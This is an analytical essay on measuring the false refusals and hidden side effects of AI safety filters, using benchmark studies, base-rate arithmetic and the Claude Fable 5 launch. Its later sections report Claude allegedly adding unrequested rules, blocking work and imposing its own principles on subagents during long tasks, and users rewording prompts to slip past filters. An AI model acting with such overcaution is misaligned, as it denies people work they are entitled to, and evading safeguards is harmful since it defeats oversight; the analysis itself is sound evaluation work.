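Phrase matching can produce much larger errors. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) re-examines 28,000 answers from tests of add-on defences for models that process images and text. Phrase matching had flagged 7,532 of them as refusals, but the audit estimated about 138. The excess came mainly from defences that add a written rationale around the answer, so the matched phrases were probably in the rationale. Phrase matching also missed 27 of the 31 refusals that came directly from the system.

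Flagging responses that contain a refusal phrase can work when someone checks the flags against the actual answers. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a hand check of one set confirmed 63 of 67 flagged responses as refusals, including all 54 that began with the phrase. The other four had the phrase in the middle of a substantive answer. The check covered only flagged responses, so it provides little evidence about refusals that were worded differently.

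Language models judge refusals better than they judge harm. The two models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal rates but 0.356 on harmful compliance. A developer can therefore trust an automated count of false refusals more than an automated count of harmful compliance, provided the prompts really are harmless.

That proviso is often in doubt. Cui and colleagues found that their panel of models passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. If 10% of the candidate prompts were toxic, about 1.8% of those that passed would still be toxic, or about 1,400 in a set of 80,000. The hard subset could contain a higher share, because it consists of prompts that models refused, and models are more likely to refuse dangerous ones. A model that rightly refused these prompts would lose points. MS-XSB has a similar problem with its fictional scenarios, such as a question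 about how to use magic to suffocate someone unnoticed, because attackers also use fiction to disguise real requests.

Public test sets also become less useful with age. Cui and colleagues reported that by 2024 Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts properly. The model may have improved in general, or its developer may have trained it on the published prompts or close imitations, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. A developer evaluating a change should keep some test prompts private and write new ones after the training data are fixed.

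Treating every answer that isn't a refusal as a success also distorts the results. In RefusalBench, models strictly refused 20.0% of benign prompts, but they gave a softer form of refusal to about another 18.0%, mostly an answer with substantive parts missing. For a researcher who needed the missing part, that may be no better than a refusal. XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if the answer is wrong. In *BioFirewall*'s screening task, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing, but it also let every toxin through. A useful test therefore grades the content of the answers and includes harmful prompts as well as harmless ones.

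Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt. Weidener and colleagues repeated part of their test under four other system prompts. The overall refusal rates of Anthropic's models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three models changed by 27 to 87 points. A company building an app on one of those three models can't assume a published score applies to its app, and has to run the test with its own system prompt.

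### Refusals per request, session, user and field

Developers measure refusal rates in live traffic differently, so their figures are hard to compare. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of 0.38 percentage points over the refusals the model already made on Claude.ai. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a rate of 0.05%, which counts everything the newer filter would have stopped in a shadow run on production traffic. A shadow run records a filter's decisions without acting on them, so it can't include the extra blocks that occur when users are refused, rephrase the question and are refused again.

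Neither figure is strictly a false positive rate, because both include any harmful requests in the traffic. If such requests are very rare, the difference hardly matters.

For Claude Fable 5 at launch, the published figure was "under 5% of sessions". This sounds a hundred times worse than 0.05%, but a session contains many requests, and one block is enough to count it. Suppose that a session has 20 requests, that a user makes 300 requests a month, and that each request has the same independent chance of a block. These are invented assumptions, and they give:

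| Requests blocked | Sessions with at least one block | Users with at least one block in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 0.26% | 5.0% | 54% |
| 0.38% | 7.3% | 68% |

On these assumptions, blocks in 5% of sessions correspond to about one blocked request in 400. In reality, blocks cluster, because someone who works on infectious diseases asks about them repeatedly. The blocked sessions might therefore come mostly from the same people, while most users never see a block.

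The right denominator for a false refusal rate depends on how much a single block affects. With Fable 5's fallback, one block could affect the rest of the conversation, so the session was a sensible unit. For automated work, the unit should be the task. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of a research pipeline can stop the whole pipeline. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a refusal that stops the run, only about 60% of runs will finish.

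Averages over all users hide the most serious cases. Suppose 500 of a million requests come from virologists, and a filter blocks 450 of those and 50 of the rest. It blocks only 0.05% of all requests, which looks excellent, but it blocks 90% of the virologists' requests and is useless to them.

RefusalBench suggests that real systems can behave this way. Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure, 83.6% of those about designing enzymes, and all of those about making proteins more stable, though there were only three of these. A developer who sets a threshold on general chatbot conversations, as Anthropic did with WildChat, will see few such requests. To protect legitimate specialists, the developer needs to measure a separate rate for each field in which the filter is likely to fire. The developer also needs to check separately for differences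 between groups of users.

### Why most alarms are false

When one request in 1,000 was harmful, as in the earlier invented example, about eleven in twelve blocks were mistakes. If dangerous requests are rarer still, even a much more accurate filter can do worse. Take a million requests, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones. These numbers are invented, but the two false positive rates match Anthropic's published figures:

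| | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 500 | about 3,800 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.25% |

The last row follows from a general formula:

share correct = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of all requests that are dangerous, t the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Because b is only 0.00001, raising t from 95% to 100% adds just half a correct block per million requests, which barely changes the share of blocks that are correct. Reducing f matters far more. For half the blocks to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000 harmless requests.

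Stopping nine or ten serious attempts may be worth making five hundred people rephrase a question. But if only one blocked request in 54 is dangerous, a single block is very weak evidence against the person who sent it, and automatically closing accounts after one block would punish mostly innocent users.

### Auditing blocks and appeals

To find out how many blocks are mistakes, someone has to read a sample of them. The sample should be random within each group that matters, such as each classifier and each field, with extra cases from small groups. It should include outright refusals, rerouted requests and answers that stopped halfway. Reviewers need to know the subject well enough to recognise routine work, and they should not see the filter's score, which would bias them towards agreeing with it. Mixing in some requests that the filter let through makes it harder for reviewers to guess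 its decision, and may also reveal requests it should have blocked.

A simple choice between harmful and harmless isn't enough, because some blocks are deliberate. Reviewers can sort each request into one of these groups:

- harmful;
- probably harmless, but inside the safety margin;
- harmless and outside the margin;
- impossible to judge from the conversation.

Better training data may reduce the mistakes outside the margin, but those inside it need a policy change. The last group should stay separate because a question like the nurse's about paracetamol looks the same whoever sends it. Counting all such requests as harmless would overstate the false positive rate, and counting them all as harmful would understate it.

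Small audits can easily mislead. In the invented example with a false positive rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 100 blocked requests has about a 15% chance of containing no dangerous ones. A reviewer who found none might conclude that the filter catches no dangerous requests, although it catches 95% of them.

Appeals are cheaper than audits, but the users who make them aren't representative. To appeal, a user must notice the block, know that they can appeal and think it worth the trouble. Many will rephrase the question or use another company's model instead. Some won't realise that they received a shortened answer, and an automated agent may record an error and stop. Attackers can appeal too, so an appeal doesn't prove that a request was harmless. Appeals can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody had thought to test for, but fewer appeals may only mean that users have given up.

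### How much a sample can tell

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 5,000 harmless conversations and it blocks 19, or 0.38%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.24% to 0.59%, with the upper end more than twice the lower. If the conversations come from a small number of users, they resemble each other and the uncertainty is even greater.

A sample of 5,000 conversations is far too small to measure a rate near 0.05%, because the developer should expect only two or three blocks. Three blocks would give an interval from about 0.02% to 0.18%. If the filter blocked nothing, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.06%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size. To measure a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value, the developer would need roughly 190,000 conversations.

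Even a larger general sample gives little information about a small field. If virologists send 500 of every million requests, a random sample of 5,000 will contain two or three of theirs, and a filter that blocks 90% of their work will barely change the overall false refusal rate. The developer has to collect virology requests separately, and a few hundred would be enough to reveal the problem.

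## Finding side effects that refusal rates do not show

At launch, Anthropic deliberately set Claude Fable 5's filters to block almost all biology questions. The filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, a figure that did not show how heavily they affected people asking about biology. Other side effects never appear in a refusal rate, because a model can answer but do the work badly, and customers who give up on it no longer add to the count of refusals. To find such effects, a developer has to work out what each would look like and then search for it.

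### Unequal burdens

A safeguard that reacts to alarming words may also react to the name of a religion or nationality. It may then refuse a larger share of harmless requests that mention the name than of similar requests that don't.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested for false refusals on a task that content moderators might need. They asked nine models to detoxify toxic posts from three English collections while keeping each post's meaning. The request was harmless even though the posts were hateful. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one collection to 32.5% for Mixtral on another, counting answers that added moral advice to the rewritten text as refusals.

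To compare groups, Im and colleagues calculated a bias ratio:

bias ratio = group's share of the refused posts / group's share of all posts

This ratio is roughly the refusal rate for posts about the group divided by the overall refusal rate. It averaged 1.63 for posts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. At these ratios, a model that refused 10% of all posts would refuse about 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender and sex. It would then refuse a moderator cleaning up attacks on immigrants about twice as often as one cleaning up sexist abuse.

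The ratios don't adjust for how toxic the posts were. The models tended to refuse the more toxic posts, so part of the difference could be because posts about nationality were more toxic. The refusal labels are also imperfect. Another language model, Phi-4, labelled the answers, and it agreed with one human annotator on 83.5% of 200 answers, while two humans agreed with each other on 94.5%.

Refusal rates also differed between languages. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The posts came from different collections, so language alone may not explain the gap. Im and colleagues suspect that models refuse little in Chinese because they fail to recognise hateful content in it. When they translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify them and translated the results back, refusals on one collection fell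 from 11.78% to 1.09%. A low refusal rate in one language can mean that the safeguard is weak in that language, so developers also need to test harmful requests in each language.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied identity more directly. They asked 16 small and medium-sized open-weight models how one of 15 kinds of person, such as a Muslim person or a transgender woman, would judge a text. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, or rate a text's politeness or offensiveness. Testing every combination of text, persona and prompt wording would have taken too long, so the researchers randomly sampled about 127,000 prompts per model.

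Refusal rates averaged 1.4% for the logic task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. Naming a persona could raise the rate considerably. Qwen1.5 32B refused 17.3% of the offensiveness prompts that named a persona and none of those that didn't. Across models and tasks, the rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a White one, 8.3% for a Muslim one and 4.3% for a man.

A statistical analysis found that the choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of prompts and the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Newer Qwen models also refused less, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models.

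These results are weak evidence about how current products treat their users. The persona was someone whose opinion the model had to imitate, not the person asking, and a model may have good reason not to speak for all Black people. The high rate for the White persona suggests that any mention of race could trigger a refusal. The researchers also counted every answer that began with "No," as a refusal. Some prompts began with "Would", so the count may include a few real answers.

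Evidence on dialect is older. Im and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Albert Xu and others, which found that methods for making language models less toxic worked worse on African American English. Those methods differ from the filters of 2026, so the problem may not persist, but the finding is a reason to test for it. A developer can have speakers of a dialect rewrite harmless requests without changing their meaning, then compare how often the filter blocks each version. Reliably detecting a rise in the block rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 requests per version if the two samples were independent. Matched pairs like these usually need fewer.

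### Safeguards that block defenders

A defender often needs the same help as an attacker. Someone repairing a program first has to find its flaws, and a moderator has to show the model the hateful post. The refusals in the detoxification study blocked protective work, as did the refusals of biological screening that *BioFirewall* measured.

In cybersecurity, the public evidence on Fable consists mostly of Anthropic's statements and anecdotes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, acknowledges that the cybersecurity filter will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses, because the company chose a wider safety margin in response to the model's greater hacking ability. Fable 5.1 allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities. Its filters make fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those of Claude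 Opus 5. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports that Anthropic claims a 60% reduction in false positives. None of these statements gives the share of defensive work that the filter stops or how long it delays a repair.

Users began posting examples of blocked requests soon after Fable 5's launch. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the biology and cybersecurity filters seemed quite sensitive. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, also called the safeguards a little too trigger-happy. The posted examples show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people post the blocks that surprise them.

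Some researchers may avoid refusals by changing their wording. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a user who claimed that Fable would help him study the inner workings of models as long as he kept mentioning safety and never wrote "improve". Another user had removed every reference to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Thezvi thinks both were probably joking. If people do work this way, the logs will record successful requests but not the effort spent rewording them, and attackers can learn the same tricks.

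A better test would give defenders a fixed set of real tasks, such as repairing known vulnerabilities, with the filter on and off. The developer would record how many tasks they finish, how long they take and how many flaws they miss. Refusal counts could overlook some of the harm, because a weaker model used as a fallback may answer every question and still miss a flaw. A filter that slows attackers and defenders equally could still favour the attacker, who may need only one flaw while the defender has to find them all.

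### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters notified users of a fallback, but at launch another safeguard operated without notifying them. It targeted requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as how to build the computing systems that train them. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its help less effective.

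Willison (2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, which lists three methods. Prompt modification changes the instructions that the model receives. Steering vectors add numbers to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights that alter the model's answers. Counting refusals would not have detected any of these interventions, because the model answered every request.

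At launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The revised card no longer includes a figure. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent as many requests as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. Large AI developers probably send far more than the average, so the true share may have been much lower.

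Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company restricted this kind of work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that those most willing to break the terms would ignore them.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried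 about scientists who develop AI methods to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

The secrecy troubled even people who accepted strict filters. Lambert considered the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and called the hidden one appalling. Understanding AI also reports a worry that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

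Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, a day after the launch, and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and apps using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change and wrote that Anthropic should drop the whole category.

In explaining why it originally chose a hidden safeguard, Anthropic warned that a visible one would block more harmless requests. Users can reword a request until a visible safeguard stops blocking it, so the filter has to cover many more wordings, which produces more false positives. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers can't see which wordings it blocks. As an invented example, suppose a filter catches 90% of the wordings of a forbidden request, and an attacker who can see the blocks tries ten independent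 wordings. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. To reduce that chance to about 10%, the filter would have to catch 99% of wordings. With the same classifier, that requires a lower threshold, which also blocks more harmless requests.

The argument is sound, but it omits the harm to users whose requests the safeguard never affected. Language models often make mistakes, so a researcher who received a poor answer couldn't tell an ordinary error from deliberate interference. thezvi argues that worrying about hidden interference in 3% of requests is much worse for users than a visible downgrade in 0.3%. He also notes that every AI company's training suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see. But Anthropic had planned to detect particular customers' requests and deliberately give them worse help, which makes the product much harder to trust.

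Secrecy also protects least against the most capable opponents. A rival AI developer could test Fable on problems the developer has already solved and notice the poor results. An independent tester could do the same openly by sending several models tasks from the restricted field and equally difficult tasks from other fields, then having experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. An unusually large drop in one model's scores in the restricted field would suggest a hidden limit, though a gap in that model's training could look the same.

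### Over-caution in long tasks

In November 2026, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Clubic reports that Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who had worked with Anthropic, believed the model was trying to compromise his AI research. When he confronted it, Claude admitted only to a mistake. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper.AI, complained that Claude had quietly added rules to his matching algorithm to cancel out preferences about skin colour. He also said that it had blocked a model for estimating IQ and imposed its own ethical principles on the subagents it directed.

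Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed part of the problem to over-caution, according to Infobae. During a long task, Claude may write itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had observed this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its internal work. Arbus advised that, until a later version fixes this, users tell Claude to review the rules it has set itself and delete those it no longer needs.

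Anthropic's use of a hidden safeguard in June is documented, and the company says its models can be over-cautious in long sessions. The claim that Claude deliberately sabotaged research in November is still an accusation. Claude's admissions are weak evidence for it, because models tend to agree with users who press them. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, made this point in Clubic, noting that a model may confess to an error even when its decision was sensible.

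Part of Arbus's reply could raise suspicion. Infobae reports, as reassurance, that Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 to perform about as well as Opus 5.5 in research on language models. Clubic describes this as an admission that Anthropic limited abilities that could accelerate AI development. If Clubic is right, the limit is public but no single answer shows it, and a researcher who expected Fable 5.2 to outperform Opus 5.5 at this work could easily mistake the limit for sabotage.

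The competing explanations predict different results, so users can test them by repeating the same task under different conditions:

| Explanation | Short, fresh session | Long session | Long session after clearing self-set rules | Equally hard task in another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-caution | Works well | Gets worse | Recovers | Also gets worse in long sessions |
| Limit on AI research | Works poorly | Works poorly | Still works poorly | Works well |
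| Ordinary mistakes | Occasional errors | More errors as the task grows | Little change | Similar errors |

Several causes may operate at once. A model's answers vary, so a single session proves little and the tests need repeated runs, ideally with outside graders. Kozloski's complaint may not fit any row, since Claude's ordinary training could have led it to object to racial preferences.

A developer looking for over-caution should measure how often long tasks succeed and read the rules the model writes as it works. A refusal count would not reveal the problem, because an agent can accept a task, restrict itself without good reason and deliver a worse result.

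### Distorted test results

A filter can also change what a benchmark measures. According to the Fable 5 system card, the model scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its filters don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that Fable 5 was bad at cybersecurity, when another model had produced many of the answers.

Suppose the protected model would score 80 on a benchmark, the fallback model would score 60, and the filter reroutes a quarter of the tasks. If the rerouted tasks are no harder than the rest, the expected score is

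0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75

Without a fallback, each blocked task counts as a failure and the score is 0.75 × 80 = 60. The same model therefore scores 75 or 60 depending on whether the fallback is turned on. The rerouted tasks may also be unusually hard or easy, so a tester can't recover the underlying score by dropping them. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't report Fable 5's result on the programming benchmark ProgramBench because reconstructing a compiled program triggers the cybersecurity filter.

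Testers can avoid this confusion by recording which model answered each task and reporting the share of tasks that the filter blocked or rerouted. Anyone estimating how dangerous the model would be after a jailbreak needs results without the filters, which is why Anthropic runs many of its risk tests on Mythos. Outsiders without access to Mythos can't repeat those tests. The hidden safeguard was worse for testers because they had no record of which answers it had weakened.

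### Privacy, delay and lost users

Some layers need data that customers would rather not share. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 overrode its earlier agreements to keep no customer data. Anthropic logs human access to the data, doesn't train on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. These limits reduce the risk but don't help a company that has promised its own clients that no outsider will keep their data. In September, ITPro reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers store the data in cloud systems they control. A developer can estimate the burden by counting the customers who stay on an older model because they cannot accept the retention rule.

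Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic chose the hidden version of its AI-development safeguard partly because a robust visible one would have delayed Fable's launch. During such a delay, users go without the benefits of a better model, which a refusal rate can't measure because the model isn't yet available. After launch, a filter adds computing costs, and users lose time when they reword requests or repeat failed tasks.

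Eventually some users may leave for models with weaker safeguards. The public evidence for this is anecdotal. Schirano said that he had set up an internal rule to stop requests going to Claude, but one company's decision doesn't show how many others have done the same. A developer can easily overlook such departures because they make the refusal rate fall. The invented filter described earlier blocks 450 of 500 virology requests and 50 of the other 999,500. If four-fifths of the virology requests move elsewhere, its overall block rate will fall from 0.05% to 0.014%, even though it still blocks 90 of the remaining 100. To notice the departures, the developer has to track how many specialists still use the model after being blocked and ask those who left where they went.

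## Weighing the harm a layer does against the harm it prevents

A safety layer prevents harm but also blocks useful work. To decide whether to keep it, a developer has to measure both effects in the same unit, usually money. Deaths and lost privacy are hard to express in money, but a developer who declines to price them still does so implicitly when choosing a blocking threshold.

### The comparison per million requests

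A layer is worth keeping when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its false refusals, its running costs and its side effects. For a million requests:

D × m × h × S > F × c + R + E

The first three terms on the left give the layer's marginal protection: D is the number of dangerous requests, m the share that only this layer stops, and h the uplift, or added chance of harm, from an answer. S is the size of that harm. On the right, F is the number of false refusals, c the average harm from each, R the running costs, and E the harm from side effects such as lost privacy.

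Take one filter against a rare catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, and another against ordinary fraud. Each makes 500 false refusals per million requests, at $20 each. All these values are invented, and R and E are zero for now:

| | Catastrophe filter | Fraud filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests (D) | 10 | 10 |
| Share only this filter stops (m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Added chance of harm (h) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
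| Size of the harm (S) | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of false refusals | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The developer should keep the catastrophe filter unless its running costs and side effects exceed $40,000. The fraud filter costs twice as much as it saves, so the developer should narrow or remove it.

Both verdicts depend on h, the input nobody knows well. If an answer raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in a million, the catastrophe filter prevents $5,000 of harm and is no longer worth its cost. If the added chance of fraud is 1 in 100, the fraud filter prevents $50,000 of harm and is worth keeping. A developer with enough traffic can measure F to within 20%, but no existing test can measure h to within a factor of ten.

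Calculating the value of h at which the verdict changes is often more useful than estimating h directly. The catastrophe filter breaks even at 1 in 500,000 and the fraud filter at 1 in 500. The developer can then ask experts whether the true value is higher or lower, which is easier to answer than what the value is.

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) applied this break-even method to US security budgets. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that spending reduced the risk by 90%, it would pay for itself by preventing one attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, with losses of about $200 billion, every 60 years. They write that some people might find that frequency plausible, while others might consider 2001 an aberration. The calculation narrows the disagreement to how often such attacks would occur.

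### What researchers have estimated for biology

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He assumed that AI systems enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also help plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises in his model from 0.15% to 1.0%. That means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion.

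If one developer's filter prevented 1% of the $100 billion loss, the $1 billion saved would offset 50 million false refusals a year at $20 each. But the loss estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for total deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and the median answers of eleven reviewers imply an increase of about 6,000 deaths, half his figure.

The share of this risk that filters could remove is even less certain. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%,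 so the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. DNA screening might account for most of that reduction, so the survey gives no value of m for filters alone.

Such estimates also change with new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak after the randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no measurable advantage in the laboratory. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold advantage, the risk would only double. By their estimate, a developer who multiplied h by five after such a trial would overstate what the filter prevents.

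Another method, proposed in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), is to estimate how long an attack would take without an AI assistant, with an unprotected one and with a safeguarded one, and how many people would spend that long in each case. Suppose one person would spend the 1,000 hours an attack takes without AI, ten would spend the 100 hours it takes with an unprotected model, and three would spend the 500 hours it takes when they also have to get around the filters. The unprotected model then adds nine attempts, and the filters prevent seven of them. This method counts the benefit of slowing attackers down even if everyone who persists gets through, but it is hard to find out how many people would persist.

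### When to block a single request

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single request. Let p be the probability that the request is dangerous, and let L = h × S be the expected loss from letting a dangerous request through. Blocking does damage only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Letting the request through does damage only if it is dangerous, at an expected cost of p × L. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

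p × L > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule for classifiers when some errors do more harm than others. Elkan points out that a bank can be right to decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

For the catastrophe filter, L is $10,000 and the threshold is 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. For the fraud filter, L is $1,000 and the threshold is about 2%. Each filter blocks 500 harmless requests and 5 dangerous ones that nothing else would stop, so about 1% of its blocks are correct. That is well above the catastrophe filter's threshold but only half the fraud filter's.

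The fraud filter might still be worth keeping if the developer narrows it. Suppose its 100 highest-scoring blocks include 4 of the 5 dangerous requests. Those 100 blocks prevent $4,000 of fraud and cost $1,920 (96 harmless requests at $20 each). The other 405 blocks prevent $1,000 of fraud and cost $8,080, so the developer should stop making them.

The rule requires the probability that a request is dangerous, and a classifier's score usually isn't that probability. Dangerous examples make up a far larger share of the classifier's training data than of real traffic. Suppose half the training examples were dangerous and the classifier gives a request a score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 in the training mix. If only 10 in a million real requests are dangerous, the developer has to multiply those odds by about 1 in 100,000 to correct for the difference, which leaves a probability of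 about 0.1%. The catastrophe filter should therefore let this request through.

Elkan derives this correction by assuming that the dangerous examples in training resemble the dangerous requests in real use, and that the harmless examples resemble the harmless requests. Attackers who disguise their requests break that assumption, so a developer also has to check samples of real requests at each score level.

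A fallback lowers c, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. If it lowers c from $20 to $2, the catastrophe filter's threshold falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, and the filter can justifiably block requests ten times less likely to be dangerous. This helps explain how a developer could defend a filter as broad as the one Claude Fable 5 had for biology at launch.

But an attacker gets the weaker answer too. If the fallback model's answer leads to an expected loss of K, rerouting a dangerous request prevents only L − K, and the threshold becomes

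p > c / (c + L − K)

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, the fallback for biology, can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can, so K should be lower than L. But a weaker model may write a scam email as well as a stronger one. In that case L − K is zero, the threshold is 1, and rerouting isn't worthwhile however little it inconveniences users.

### Competing views of the trade-off

Anthropic defends Fable 5's broad biology filter on the grounds that S is large, since misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, making a similar argument about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Kaplan said that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions. Anthropic wasn't sure that Opus 4 could help someone cause a pandemic, but it couldn't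 rule that out and preferred to be cautious. On this view, one epidemic would be far worse than frustrating even a very large number of biologists.

But if S is large enough, the same argument justifies blocking every request. If the catastrophe costs $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, L is $10 million and the threshold falls to 2 in a million. Since 10 in a million requests are dangerous, the average request is already above the threshold, so by this argument the developer should switch the model off.

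The best reply is that p varies widely between requests. A request for a poem is almost never dangerous, so even a tiny threshold permits most uses and restricts only the fields in which a catastrophe could begin. Kaplan described Anthropic's aim in similar terms, saying the company wanted to block help with pandemic-scale weapons rather than with every biological weapon that might kill people. A large S can't excuse careless refusals in other fields that prevent no catastrophe, such as when Llama 3 8B, in tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, refused to create a website because it would feature "debatable content".

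Mueller and Stewart add that public officials should be roughly neutral towards risk, because money spent on one frightening danger could save more lives elsewhere. A developer who follows this advice uses the best estimate of S, including economic and psychological damage, and doesn't raise it further just because the harm is dreadful.

Critics of broad filters argue that a refusal is itself a harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad bans on topics restrict legitimate defenders too much. It proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated purpose, which attackers can fake. In one example, three leading models refused a request but complied when only its introduction changed.

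Their framework scores five properties that correspond roughly to the terms of the formula. The developer estimates how much of an attack the answer would complete and how much expertise it would supply, which together indicate h. The damage the attack could do indicates S, the benefit to defenders indicates c, and the frequency of legitimate requests indicates F. Scanning a private program for common vulnerabilities contributes little to an attack. Writing code to exploit them contributes much more, and finding targets on the internet and running the code against them completes most of the attack.

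Elkan's work shows why a developer has to count a false refusal as a harm, even if the refused user is no worse off than if the model didn't exist. Measured from that starting point, a useful answer is a gain of $20, and the filter takes the gain away. The comparison comes out the same from either starting point, as long as the developer doesn't switch between them.

Linder and colleagues give the strongest objection to their own view. A small fraction of cyberattacks causes most of the damage, while many defenders each benefit a little. A filter that inconveniences thousands of defenders may still be worthwhile if it stops one of the most damaging attacks. Attackers can also split a dangerous task into requests that each look minor, in which case judging each request by its content would underestimate L.

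A more practical complaint is that filters mostly burden honest people. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on the blog ./techtipsy, describes how Claude found a security flaw in an engineer's own product, but the safeguards then stopped it from making the repair. Applying for an exemption would have meant waiting several working days, showing an identity document and letting Anthropic retain the data. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped to fix it. The post argues that criminals use unguarded models without asking anyone's permission.

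If that is true for a given task, h is close to zero, and the false refusals bring almost no benefit. In *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, Mueller similarly argues that terrorists can turn from a protected building to an unprotected one of about equal consequence. The argument depends on the substitute being about equal. GLM 5.3 presumably is for exploiting this flaw, but not for tasks that only the strongest models can do.

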